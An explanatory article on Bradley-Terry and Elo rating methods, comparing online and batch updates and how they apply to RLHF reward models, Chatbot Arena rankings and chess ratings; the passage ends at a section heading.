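# Online and offline rating updates in preference learning, and what is lost when a reward model is fitted only once

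## What are preference ratings and reward models, and what does "online" mean?

A preference rating is a number that summarises how an item fares in head-to-head comparisons with others. Chess federations rate players this way from game results. AI developers do something similar with text. People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and developers use thousands of these choices to train a neural network, called a reward model, to score any answer. The developers then train a second model, called the policy, to write answers that score highly.

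Both kinds of score can be wrong. A chess player whose rating is too high loses more games than the rating predicts, so the rating falls as the player keeps playing. In the most common set-up for preference learning, nobody corrects the score of an overrated answer. The people who compared answers have finished their work, and the answer may never have been in their dataset. Meanwhile, training pushes the policy towards exactly such answers. The terminology makes this problem harder to see, because researchers call the same procedure "online" or "offline" depending on which part of it they mean.

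### From comparisons to scores

A comparison is a judgement that one of two items is better than the other. Researchers collect comparisons partly because people struggle to give consistent fine-grained scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports this difficulty, and also that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in tests on artificial tasks. Comparisons are noisy too. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the researchers agreed with one another about which of two summaries was better only 73% of the time. A sensible scoring system therefore predicts the probability that one item will be judged better than the other.

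The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item i a positive strength pᵢ, and the chance that i beats j is i's share of their combined strength. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gets from there to the form that reward models use by writing each strength as e raised to a score sᵢ:

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

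The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance of winning, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%.

The fitted scores are the ones that make the observed comparisons most probable. They maximise the log-likelihood, which is the sum over all comparisons of log σ(winner's score − loser's score). Suppose four people compare answers A and B, and three prefer A. If d is A's lead over B, the log-likelihood is 3 log σ(d) + log σ(−d). Equal scores give −2.77. A lead of two points raises this to −2.51 but makes B's single win very unlikely. The log-likelihood is highest when σ(d) equals the observed share of people who preferred A, three quarters. This happens at d = log 3, or about 1.10, where the log-likelihood is −2.25.

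The four judgements determine only the difference between the scores. A could have 1.10 and B zero, or A 101.10 and B 100, and the judgements would fit equally well. Reward models leave even more freedom, because people compare answers to the same prompt (the question or instruction that the model receives). Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one can add a different constant for every prompt without changing the fit. If an answer to one prompt scores 5 and an answer to another scores 3, the comparisons alone do not determine which answer is better.

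The sum also leaves out any answer that nobody compared. If there were a third answer C that appeared in none of the four judgements, they would not constrain its score. A reward model would still give C a score, since it computes scores from text, but that score would be an extrapolation and might be good or bad.

### The three steps of RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to human comparisons and train a policy on its scores. For example, Stiennon and colleagues used RLHF to teach language models to summarise Reddit posts.

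The team first collected comparisons, in which a labeller read a post and two summaries of it and chose the better summary. The summaries came from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the people who wrote the posts. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons.

Next they fitted the reward model. They took a language model that had already learned to summarise from human examples, added an output layer that produces a single number, and trained the result to maximise the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood. Afterwards they shifted all the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, a harmless step given that only differences count. (Ziegler and colleagues had asked labellers to pick the best of four texts. Their formula divides e to the power of the winner's score by the sum of the same quantity over all four, and with two texts it becomes the Bradley-Terry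 probability.)

Then came the training of the policy. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more probable. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy and π_ref is the starting policy. KL stands for the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the starting policy, and β sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from settling on a single kind of answer, and it discourages answers too unlike those on which the reward model trained.

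Chen and colleagues write out the exact solution to this objective, in which the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). Real training only approximates this policy. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the ideal probabilities unchanged, but an error in one answer's score distorts them. With β at 0.5, an answer whose score is one point too high gets e², or about 7.4, times the odds it should have against a correctly scored rival. A larger β shrinks that factor, but it also shrinks the boost that good answers get, because the penalty depends only on distance from the starting policy, not on which scores are wrong.

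Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

### Four choices behind one word

In statistics, "online" usually describes how the scores are updated. Stanford's lecture course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* classes Elo ratings as online learning because an Elo update changes only the two players' ratings after each game, in proportion to how surprising the result was. A batch fit instead chooses all the scores together to best explain the whole set of comparisons. Both methods estimate the same Bradley-Terry scores. In this sense, someone who updates ratings from a file of old games, one game at a time, is learning online even if no new games are played.

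Writers on RLHF more often use "online" to mean that the dataset grows. Chen and colleagues call RLHF offline when developers have only a dataset collected in advance, and online when they can add comparisons as they go. This is separate from whether the reward model is updated one comparison at a time. For example, each round of the online procedure in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) draws answers from the current policy, obtains one new judgement on them, adds it to the dataset and refits the reward model to the whole dataset.

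Ziegler and colleagues did much the same on a larger scale. Their policy trained for two million episodes, each a prompt and an answer, while labellers kept judging new samples from it. Three quarters of the additional labels were due by the halfway point, and training paused whenever labelling fell behind. The team fitted the reward model before the first episode and then 19 more times. Each time, they started from the original language model, gave it a new output layer and trained it with one pass through all the labels collected so far. Although this involved no Elo-like rule, an overrated answer could still lose its high score, because people were judging what the policy currently wrote.

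Developers of large language models have a practical reason to work in rounds, since each update takes a lot of computation. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses the term "iterative RLHF" only for methods that gather a large batch of comparisons before each update of the policy, rather than updating after every comparison.

Whether more comparisons are coming also affects how to treat an untested answer. Optimism about the answer does little harm if a judge will soon see it, but can do a great deal of harm if no judge ever will. Chen and colleagues describe a method called value-incentivised preference optimisation, which adds a term to the fit of the reward model. The term depends on how well the best possible policy would score, under that reward model, relative to a reference policy. If the dataset will grow, the term favours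 reward models that give the best policy a high relative score. If the dataset is fixed, the term has the opposite sign and penalises those models.

On-policy sampling means training on answers drawn from the current policy. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from online feedback and describe two ways a dataset's answers can differ from those the current policy would give. The answers may come from a different model. Even if the starting policy wrote them all, the policy changes during training.

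Guo and colleagues call learning online if some preference function is available to judge new answers during training, whether that is a human labeller, a reward model or another language model. This definition is reasonable for many purposes, but it groups together judges that differ greatly in their ability to correct errors. A person who reads a new answer can notice that it is bad, whereas a frozen reward model (one that developers no longer update while the policy trains on its scores) only applies what it learned from the old comparisons. Fresh labels, meaning new comparisons by the original judge after training has begun, are the expensive part. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023), RLHF is by nature an online problem that developers turn into an offline one because asking people about every response would cost too much.

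The table places four systems by these choices.

| System | How the scores change | Does the set of comparisons grow? | Whose play or answers are in use | Who judges them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess Elo | After each game | Yes | Players at their current strength | The result of the game |
| RLHF with a frozen reward model | One batch fit, then no change | No | The current policy's | The frozen reward model |
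| DPO on a fixed dataset | Batch fit of the policy itself | No | Answers from before training, often by other models | The original judge, before training only |
| RLHF with repeated human labelling | A new batch fit in each round | Yes | The current policy's | People in each round, and the latest reward model in between |

Ziegler and colleagues' method belongs in the bottom row, as does the one in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). In the 2021 paper, labellers compared outputs from the best policy so far, a new reward model was trained on their choices, and the cycle was repeated many times.

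### The awkward case

In RLHF with a frozen reward model, every score derives from the same fixed set of comparisons. The process looks like interaction because the policy keeps writing new answers and each one is scored immediately. But if the reward model overrates an answer, the policy can produce it ten thousand times and receive the same inflated score each time. Similarly, if a chess federation stopped holding games and entered its own predictions as the results, ratings would never change, because the recorded results would always match the predicted ones.

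So the sampling is online but the preferences are static, and some researchers describe it this way. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes reward models as typically learning offline from preference datasets and then supplying feedback in an online phase. Guo and colleagues call the reinforcement learning step of RLHF consistently online, but they add that the most common practice is to train the reward model on answers from some source other than the policy it later scores.

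Surveys have to classify each method as online or offline, and they disagree about which methods are which. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods by how they obtain their training samples, so it classifies RLHF as online and DPO on a fixed dataset as offline. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) classifies them the same way because RLHF generates new responses during training. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) also gives RLHF as its example of online learning, but it uses "online" to mean that rounds of sampling and labelling enlarge the dataset, which doesn't happen when the reward model is frozen. RLHF with a frozen reward model is offline under Chen and colleagues' definition.

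Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that the field has no unified definition of "online". For simplicity, they treat the reward model's output as a signal from the environment, which makes RLHF online. They also report the opposing view that a static reward model cannot consistently stand in for the environment, so RLHF with a fixed one is offline. The opposing view is more useful when the concern is whether a score that is too high can ever be lowered.

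The meaning of "online" has changed even within one research group. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used "online" for collecting human labels throughout training and "offline" for collecting them only on the original model's samples. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues, several of them the same people, said they had moved entirely to the "offline" setting. They repeatedly sent labellers large batches of comparisons and retrained their models on everything collected so far. Under most later definitions this is online RLHF, because the dataset grew and included summaries from the current policy.

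## How does an Elo update correct a wrong rating?

The physicist Arpad Elo developed his rating system for chess in 1959, and the World Chess Federation adopted it in 1970. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (Cortez and Tossounian, 2024) lists later uses including Go, football, Scrabble, several video games and the ranking of large language models. The step size mainly determines how fast an overrated player's rating falls, but whether it reaches the correct value depends on the results and the opponents.

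### The rule and where it comes from

Before a game between players i and j, their ratings Rᵢ and Rⱼ give a predicted score for i:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

After the game, i's new rating is

Rᵢ + K × (S − E)

where S is the actual score: 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Player j's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The step size K controls how much one game can change a rating, and *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026) presents the standard system with K = 16. *SciArena* (2025) gives the same formula, 400 included, for rating AI models.

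The 400 only sets the units. A 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one, and a 200-point lead gives a predicted score of 0.76. FIFA, which rates national football teams in the same way, uses 600. E is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, applied to the rating difference divided by 400/ln 10, or about 174, so one unit of Bradley-Terry score equals about 174 Elo points.

The update itself also comes from the Bradley-Terry model. Let d be i's lead over j in Bradley-Terry units. A single game then contributes

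S log σ(d) + (1 − S) log σ(−d)

to the log-likelihood. The slope of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), and the slope of log σ(−d) is −σ(d), so the slope of the whole expression is

S(1 − σ(d)) − (1 − S)σ(d) = S − σ(d)

This slope is the actual score minus the predicted score. Raising i's score increases the lead and raising j's reduces it, so the slope has opposite signs for the two players. It is zero for everyone who did not play. Adding a small multiple μ of the slope to i's score and subtracting the same amount from j's makes the observed result more probable. Multiplying these changes by 174 converts them to Elo points and gives the Elo rule, with K = 174μ. A K of 16 corresponds to a μ of about 0.09.

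A batch fit would add up the slopes from all the games and keep adjusting the scores until the total was zero. Elo takes one step after each game, using only that game's slope. This is stochastic gradient ascent, "stochastic" because a single game gives a noisy sample of the slope over all the games. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (Szczecinski and Djebbi, 2019) sets out this derivation and points out that Elo relied on intuition and defined no formal criterion to optimise. He also started from a curve based on the normal distribution rather than the logistic curve. According to *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026), the match with stochastic gradient ascent is exact only for the logistic curve, although the difference matters little in practice.

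Draws need an extra assumption, since the Bradley-Terry model has only wins and losses. Szczecinski and Djebbi started from the rule that a draw counts as half a win and derived a model that justifies it. In that model, i wins with probability σ(d)², loses with probability σ(−d)² and draws otherwise, so two equal players would draw half their games. The average score is still σ(d). The calculations below leave draws out.

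### A player rated 200 points too high

Suppose a player has a true strength of 1800 but a rating of 2000, and keeps playing opponents whose strength and rating are both 1800. The predicted score is 0.76, but the actual average is 0.5. With K = 16, a win adds 3.8 points and a loss subtracts 12.2. Wins and losses are equally likely, so at first the player's rating falls by about 4.2 points a game on average.

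The losses shrink along with the error. If the rating is e points too high, the average change per game is

−K × (σ(e/174) − ½)

The logistic function has a slope of ¼ at zero, so for a moderate rating error e, the expected rating change per game is roughly −K × e / (4 × 174). With K = 16, the error shrinks by about 2.3% per game and halves in about 30 games. An error of 200 points takes about 32 games to halve, because the curve is a little flatter there than the approximation assumes. After 100 games, about 21 of the 200 points remain on average.

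A larger K corrects a wrong rating faster, but it also makes the rating react more strongly to luck. In an even game, a correctly rated player gains or loses K/2 points, which adds K²/4 to the variance of the rating. The pull towards the right value removes a fraction of about K/(2 × 174) of the existing variance. The two effects balance when the variance is 174 × K/2. Szczecinski gives the same formula and a matching one for the speed of correction. The table applies both formulas to the example, using values of K typical in chess.

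| K | Average loss in the first game | Games to halve a moderate error | Typical fluctuation once the error has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 points | 48 | 29 points |
| 16 | 4.2 points | 30 | 37 points |
| 20 | 5.2 points | 24 | 42 points |
| 40 | 10.4 points | 12 | 59 points |

Szczecinski checked the formulas by running 200 simulations of 30 players with random pairings. With an average K of 20, the formula and the simulation both gave a fluctuation of 42 points. With K at 60, the formula gave 72 and the simulation 76, so the formula slightly underestimates the fluctuation when steps are large.

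These fluctuations are big enough to affect rankings. By Szczecinski's rule of thumb, a lead of √(174 × K) points, or 53 points with K = 16, gives 84% confidence that the higher-rated player is stronger. In the World Chess Federation's list for March 2026, every gap between neighbours in the top 20 was under 20 points. Noise also makes rating gaps overstate differences in strength. In the simulation with K = 60, dividing every gap by about 1.45 before using the formula gave the best predictions.

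Some of this noise is worth tolerating because players change. A player who improves by 200 points has a rating that is 200 points too low, and the same rule raises it at the same speed.

### A guarantee for any sequence of games

The half-life calculation assumed that the Bradley-Terry model and the opponents' ratings were correct. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) proves a weaker result that needs neither assumption. If ratings stay within a fixed range, the average gap between actual and predicted scores tends to zero for every player who keeps playing often enough.

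The proof takes only a few lines. Each game changes a player's rating by K × (S − E). Over n games the changes add up:

final rating − initial rating = K × (sum of S − E over the n games)

Dividing both sides by K × n gives

average of (S − E) = (final rating − initial rating) / (K × n)

If the rating stays in a fixed range, the numerator is bounded. The denominator grows with every game, so the average approaches zero.

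In the example, suppose the rating has fallen from 2000 to 1800 after 100 games. The predicted scores were then too high by an average of 200/1600, or 0.125. If the rating is still near 1800 after 1,000 games, the average error over all those games is about 0.0125.

This argument holds for any opponents and any order of games, even if players' strengths change or the results don't come from a random process. The ratings themselves do depend on the order, as *SciArena* notes.

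The ratings do not have to stay within a fixed range, as long as they grow more slowly than the number of games. For example, if a player wins every game against opponents rated 1800, their rating rises forever, but each win adds less than the last because the predicted score gets closer to 1.

Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that ratings always grow this slowly in a version of Elo that penalizes large ratings, and suggested that a finer analysis might cover ordinary Elo. One of their lemmas gives a short proof for ordinary Elo. In Bradley-Terry units, it implies that (S − E) × d, the surprise multiplied by the lead, never exceeds 0.279. One update changes the sum of all squared ratings by 2μ(S − E)d + 2μ²(S − E)², which is therefore at most 0.56μ + 2μ². So no rating can grow faster than the square root of the number of games, which is slow enough.

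They also tested the result on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people talk to two anonymous language models and vote for the better response. Each model was treated as a player and each vote as a game. With unmodified Elo updates, the average prediction error for individual models went towards zero, as expected from the theory. The largest step size reduced the error fastest but also had the highest average loss (the negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident mistakes most). The second-largest step size gave a much better balance between speed and loss. Shrinking the step size over time made the ratings smoother, and the error still went to zero, but more slowly. Adding a penalty on large ratings left a small error that did not go away.

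### What a zero average error leaves open

Elo's predictions for a player can be right on average but wrong against every opponent. Suppose a player always beats A, always loses to B, and plays each equally often. If all three have the same rating, Elo predicts a score of 0.5 in every game. The player's average score is also 0.5, so the average error is zero, even though both matchups are completely predictable and Elo gets both wrong.

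This kind of misfit is common. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight datasets, including chess, tennis, Go and Chatbot Arena, and rejected it on all eight. For most of them, they split the games into two parts, fitted the model to each, and checked whether adding the first part's ratings helped explain the second part's results. If the Bradley-Terry model were true, those added ratings would contribute only noise.

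Elo still predicted well on most of these datasets. In tennis its average loss was 0.624, against 0.682 for a method that used each pair's own past win rate. Most pairs of players have met too rarely for their past results to predict much, and a simple model has fewer parameters to fit. The advantage can disappear when there are plenty of games per player. On Hearthstone, a card game with only 27 "players" in the dataset and thousands of games for each, a more complex version of Elo did better than the standard one.

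Predictions can also have zero average error and still be poor for individual games. Suppose a player alternates between wins and losses, and the predicted score is 0.1 before every win and 0.9 before every loss. The errors cancel, but the average log loss is 2.30, compared with 0.69 for predicting 0.5 every time. A K that is too large can cause a milder version of this, because each win pushes the rating too high just before the next defeat.

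Researchers in online learning usually measure this with regret, the total loss minus the loss of the best fixed ratings chosen with hindsight. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that low average regret and zero average error do not imply each other. Step sizes that shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of games can achieve both, under suitable conditions. However, an error that appears after the step size K has become small takes a long time to correct.

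With a constant K, the ratings never settle on fixed values. Cortez and Tossounian studied ordinary Elo as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. They assumed that players have fixed true strengths, that pairings are random and that the prediction formula is correct. Under these assumptions, the effect of the starting ratings fades exponentially fast. The ratings keep fluctuating in a stable pattern, and they have some chance of coming close to any given set of values. For small K, their typical distance from the true strengths shrinks at least as fast as the square root of K as K decreases.

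### What more is true when the Bradley-Terry model holds

A rating that keeps moving can still be accurate on average. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, proved that if the Bradley-Terry model is right, the players' average ratings are close to their true strengths with high probability. The averages leave out an initial stretch of games, which gives the ratings time to get near the true strengths.

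Their bound on the squared error has one part that shrinks as the number of games grows and another that is proportional to the step size. More games do not remove the second part, because even the long-run average of an Elo rating is slightly off. In Cortez and Tossounian's simulations of two players, the stronger player's average rating was a little too high and the weaker player's a little too low, though the bias was easy to see only when K was very large. But the predicted scores are exactly right in the long run when averaged over the opponents a player is likely to meet.

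If K is small enough for the number of games, Elo matches the accuracy of the best-known batch methods over a wide range of conditions, apart from logarithmic factors, even though it uses each game only once. The proof uses a modified Elo that caps the size of ratings, which real rating systems usually don't do. In Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti's simulations, uncapped ratings stayed within a modest range as long as K was small.

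### Conditions for correction

The Elo rule changes a player's rating only after that player's games, so an overrated player who stops playing stays overrated. Correction depends on how many games the player has played, not on how many the federation has recorded. Even regular play may not be enough. Szczecinski examined six years of FIFA's men's ranking and found that the ratings of the vast majority of national teams had not converged. By his rule of thumb, convergence takes two to three times 4 × 174/K games on the chess scale, or about 90 to 130 games with K = 16.

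The results also have to reflect true strength. In chess they mostly do, because a player's rating doesn't affect who wins. *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* illustrates this with an imagined player who sees a low rating before a match and decides to play worse. Real players don't do this, so their results contradict wrong predictions.

If the results are skewed, the Elo ratings will be too. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that added more and more near-copies of prompts that put Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at a disadvantage. The Elo ratings became steadily more distorted, although no model had changed. The guarantee of zero average error would not prevent this, because it concerns only how well the predictions match the recorded results.

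Finally, an Elo update can correct a player's rating only if the opponents' ratings don't share the same error. If a player and equally rated opponents are all rated 200 points too high, the predicted score and the actual average score are both 0.5, so the player's rating doesn't change on average. This is harmless if the whole federation is rated 200 points too high, because predictions depend only on rating differences. But if only an isolated club is rated too high, the error matters when someone compares its members with players elsewhere, even if the ratings predict every game within the club perfectly.

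Correcting one rating can also make others wrong, because every point that an overrated player loses goes to an opponent whose rating may have been right. In a large, well-mixed pool, later games spread those extra points until each player has a tiny share. If two players only play each other and one starts 200 points too high, both end up about 100 points too high, and the difference between their ratings is correct.

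How well the pool is mixed can greatly affect the number of games required. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti considered two equally large groups in which players can play anyone in their own group, but only one pair can play across groups. If the organisers choose at random among the permitted pairings, the number of games needed for accurate ratings grows roughly with the cube of the number of players. If they schedule the match between groups much more often, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of players. Simulations with two groups of 20 showed the same advantage. Without any matches between the groups, it would be impossible to tell how they compare, however many games were played.

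## Does fitting all the games at once lose this correction?

Elo corrects an overrated player one game at a time. A batch fit also corrects early mistakes, without these steps, if the dataset includes the later games, because they outweigh the early ones. Neither method can use games that nobody played or recorded.

### Predicted wins equal actual wins

A batch fit adjusts the scores until the gaps between actual and predicted results add up to zero for each player. For every player i, this gives

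number of games i won = sum of σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) over all of i's games

The right-hand side is the number of wins that the fitted scores predict. In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Butler and Whelan (2000) state the condition in this form and credit it to a 1979 paper by Fienberg.

Elo has a similar but looser guarantee. The average error of the predictions it makes along the way tends to zero over a long series of games. In a batch fit, the balance is exact for any number of games, and all the predictions come from the final scores.

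A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so shuffling the games leaves a batch fit unchanged. In fact the fit uses even less information than that. The log-likelihood can be written as

(sum over players of wins × score) − (sum over games of log(e^sᵢ + e^sⱼ))

The first part depends only on how many games each player won, and the second only on who played whom. Suppose A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Reversing all three results leaves everyone with one win and the same opponents, so the fitted scores stay the same. Bühlmann and Huber showed in 1963 that this property is specific to the Bradley-Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) sets out their argument.

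There is usually no formula for the scores, so software finds them by repeated approximation. Ernst Zermelo published the standard method in 1929. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, gives a variant that reaches the same answer, in some cases over a hundred times faster. Newman also proves that the starting values don't affect the final scores, provided the games connect the players well enough for a maximum to exist. The scores from a refit therefore depend only on the games, not on the previous fit.

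### Ten lucky games

Suppose a player of average strength faces equally strong opponents whose ratings are fixed and correct. The player wins 8 of the first 10 games and 45 of the next 90. The good start is luck, and it isn't very unusual, since someone with an even chance in every game wins at least 8 out of 10 about 5.5% of the time.

A batch fit after 10 games has to predict 8 wins, so it gives the player a predicted score of 0.8 in each game. That requires a lead of log(8/2), or 1.39 in Bradley-Terry units, which is 241 Elo points. Newman's method reaches this lead in one step here, because it sets the player's strength relative to the opponents at wins divided by losses, or 4. Zermelo's method, starting from a relative strength of 1, gives 1.6, 2.08 and 2.46 in its first three steps and converges to 4.

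After 100 games the player has 53 wins and 47 losses. Refitting to all 100 games gives a lead of log(53/47), or 21 points. The error has fallen by 220 points because the 10 lucky games are now averaged with 90 ordinary ones. The remaining 21 points are well within the usual sampling error of about 35 points for 100 even games.

How an Elo rating changes depends on the order of results and the starting rating. Suppose the player starts at the correct rating, K is 16, and the two early losses come in games 5 and 10. The first win adds 8 points and the second adds 7.8. After nine games the rating is 51 points too high, and the loss in game 10 reduces the error to 42 points. If losses and wins then alternate, starting with a loss, the rating is 9 points too high after game 100. With K = 32, the error is 74 points after 10 games and also 9 points after 100.

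Elo's error at game 10 is smaller partly because its rating started at the correct value and moves slowly. If the player had been 241 points stronger than the opponents, the same ten games would have left the K = 16 rating about 200 points too low.

Suppose the federation stops recording results after game 10, though the player goes on to play the other 90 games. The batch rating stays 241 points too high, and the Elo rating stays 42 points too high, or 74 with the larger K. Neither rating can be corrected without new results, even though Elo is an online rule.

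Running Elo over the ten old games again makes the error worse. The player won 80% of those games, so each pass moves the rating closer to the level that predicts a score of 0.8. After ten passes, the K = 16 rating is about 190 points too high. The same number of updates on 100 different games left it 9 points too high. The correction came from the other 90 games, so a method loses it when new comparisons stop, whether it fits the games one at a time or all at once.

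### The same results in a different order

The two methods differ in how much weight they give each game. Suppose the 90 ordinary games come first and the 10 lucky ones last. The table shows by how many points the player is overrated in each case.

| Method | After the 10 lucky games | After all 100, lucky games first | After all 100, lucky games last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch fit | 241 | 21 | 21 |
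| Elo, K = 16 | 42 | 9 | 45 |
| Elo, K = 32 | 74 | 9 | 79 |

More extreme orders have larger effects. Elo with K = 16 would end about 140 points too low if all 53 wins came before all 47 losses, and about 180 points too high if the losses came first. This happens because each new game shrinks the influence of the earlier ones. Changing the last game from a loss to a win raises the final rating by 16 points, while the same change to game 10 raises it by about 2. In the batch fit, changing any of the 47 losses to a win adds 7 points.

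Giving recent games more weight makes sense for a chess player who is improving. But a language model doesn't improve between votes unless its developer changes it, and as long as it is unchanged, the order of the votes is arbitrary.

*Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the order of games affects Elo ratings. The team simulated 1,000 games between two models and shuffled the order of the results up to 10,000 times, starting both models at 1400 in every run. When the better model had a 60% chance of winning each game, the ratings were stable. When the chance was close to 50%, the two ratings kept crossing, and a single ordering could rank the worse model higher, especially with a large K. Averaging the ratings over at least 100 orderings removed most of the instability. Human judgements of real models showed the same pattern, with consistent ratings for a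 pair with a 64–36 split and volatile ratings for a pair with a 51–49 split.

Averaging over orders doesn't help if K is too small. In one simulation with three models, A beat B 51% of the time and B beat C 75% of the time. With K = 1, the average over 100 orderings still put B about 20 points above A. Boubdir and colleagues suggest that the updates were too small to find the right ranking. By the rule of thumb for Elo's convergence, K = 1 needs roughly 1,400 to 2,100 games per player, and reshuffling the same games doesn't add more.

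Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, compared Elo with a batch fit on 4,321 Chatbot Arena votes about 20 language models, cast by 42 people who had each voted at least 50 times. They averaged the Elo ratings over 1,000 shuffles of the votes. The two methods predicted votes almost equally well, with a mean squared error of 0.1238 for Elo and 0.1234 for the batch fit. This difference is far smaller than the reported variation of about 0.003 in each figure. The batch fit's advantage was that it gave the same ratings every time, without shuffling. A version that also estimated each voter's reliability reduced the error to 0.1208, a bigger gain than switching from Elo to the batch fit.

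### Why Chatbot Arena moved to a batch fit

Chatbot Arena began with Elo ratings in May 2023 and replaced them that December. LMSYS, the research group then running the site, explained why in a post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023). The group had seen the ratings vary considerably. It tried to choose a K small enough for stability but large enough for new models to climb quickly, and eventually averaged the ratings over 1,000 random orderings of the games. The averages were stable, but the group also calculated confidence intervals from the spread of the shuffled ratings. These intervals were too wide because they described the uncertainty of a single Elo run.

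Two of the reasons for using Elo in chess didn't apply to LMSYS. Elo lets people around the world update ratings without a central record, but LMSYS had every vote. Elo also allows for changes in strength, but most of the models on the site were static. LMSYS therefore fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the whole history of more than 130,000 votes. The average ratings were very similar to the old ones and the rankings were almost the same, but models with fewer votes now had wider confidence intervals, as they should.

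The assumption that models are static can fail, because companies can change a model they host without telling anyone. OpenAI switched GPT-4 from its March version to its June version on 27 June, and LMSYS at first counted votes for both versions as votes for one model. When LMSYS separated them, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, so a combined rating would have been inaccurate for both.

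Even the 49-point gap was hard to interpret. People might have preferred the March version, but the site's users might also have changed, and the March version had never been compared with the models that arrived after June. No method of fitting the old votes could distinguish these explanations. When LMSYS put the March version back on the site and collected 1,000 new votes, some from direct comparisons with the June version, the March version still did well.

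The site, now called Arena, still uses the Bradley-Terry model. Arena's *FAQ* lists efficiency and the ease of adding other factors, such as the style of an answer, among its reasons. Visitors keep voting, and more votes make the rankings more reliable. These new comparisons mean that an overrated model can still fall in the rankings, even though Arena no longer uses the incremental rule.

### When strengths change

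A batch fit that gives every game equal weight estimates a player's current strength poorly when that strength has changed. Suppose a player plays 100 games against opponents of equal strength, improves by 200 points, and plays 100 more against the same opponents. If the results match the probabilities, the player scores 50% in the first half and 76% in the second, or 63% overall. A batch fit to all 200 games puts the player 92 points above the opponents, which is 108 points too low. Elo with K = 16 reaches about 170 points on average, which is 30 too low, although luck typically moves it by a few dozen points either way.

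Elo also predicts these games better. Its average log loss over the 200 games is about 0.644, compared with 0.659 for the batch rating. The batch rating does worse even though it was fitted to all 200 games, because a single number cannot suit both halves of the player's career.

But a batch fit can also track a change in the player's strength. Fitting only the last 100 games would put the player close to the correct 200 points. Elo does well here because it gradually reduces the influence of old games, and an analyst can do the same in a batch fit by dropping those games or giving them less weight. It is hard to know how quickly to discount them. In the earlier example, where the player's strength never changed, dropping old games would only have made the rating noisier.

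*Matrix concentration inequalities for time-inhomogeneous Markov chains* (Zanetti, 2026) proves that Elo ratings can follow changing strengths if the Bradley-Terry model is correct at each moment and the strengths change slowly enough.

Tang and colleagues found evidence that order matters in real games. They calculated Elo ratings from online chess games played in 2014, first in the true order and then in 100 random orders. The ratings from the true order were a clear outlier (p = 0.01). If strengths and pairings had followed the same pattern all year, the true order would have looked like any other. The test can't separate changes in the players from changes in how the site paired them, and the researchers also found that chess players tend to meet opponents with similar ratings.

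They also simulated 100,000 games among 1,000 players whose chances of beating each other changed steadily, matching players with similar current ratings. Elo still predicted results reasonably well. A more complex online system, which gives each player several numbers instead of one, did much worse than it had with fixed strengths and random pairings.

These experiments support simple models over complex ones when data are sparse. They are weaker evidence for Elo over batch fitting, because Tang and colleagues compared Elo with other online systems, not with repeated refits, and used step sizes that shrank over time. Their theoretical argument is more relevant. It shows that, with suitable step sizes and ratings that stay within a fixed range, Elo's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed ratings by at most a constant times √(players/games). The best fixed ratings are a batch fit to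 the entire sequence, including games that had not yet been played when Elo made its predictions. The bound holds even if strengths drift or the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. It also allows Elo to do better than the batch fit, as it does for the player who improves.

This may help explain why Elo has lasted. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (Király and Qian, 2017) treats Elo and Bradley-Terry as online and batch training of one model, and calls the Elo update a baseline that was still difficult to beat after more than 50 years.

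### When the model is wrong

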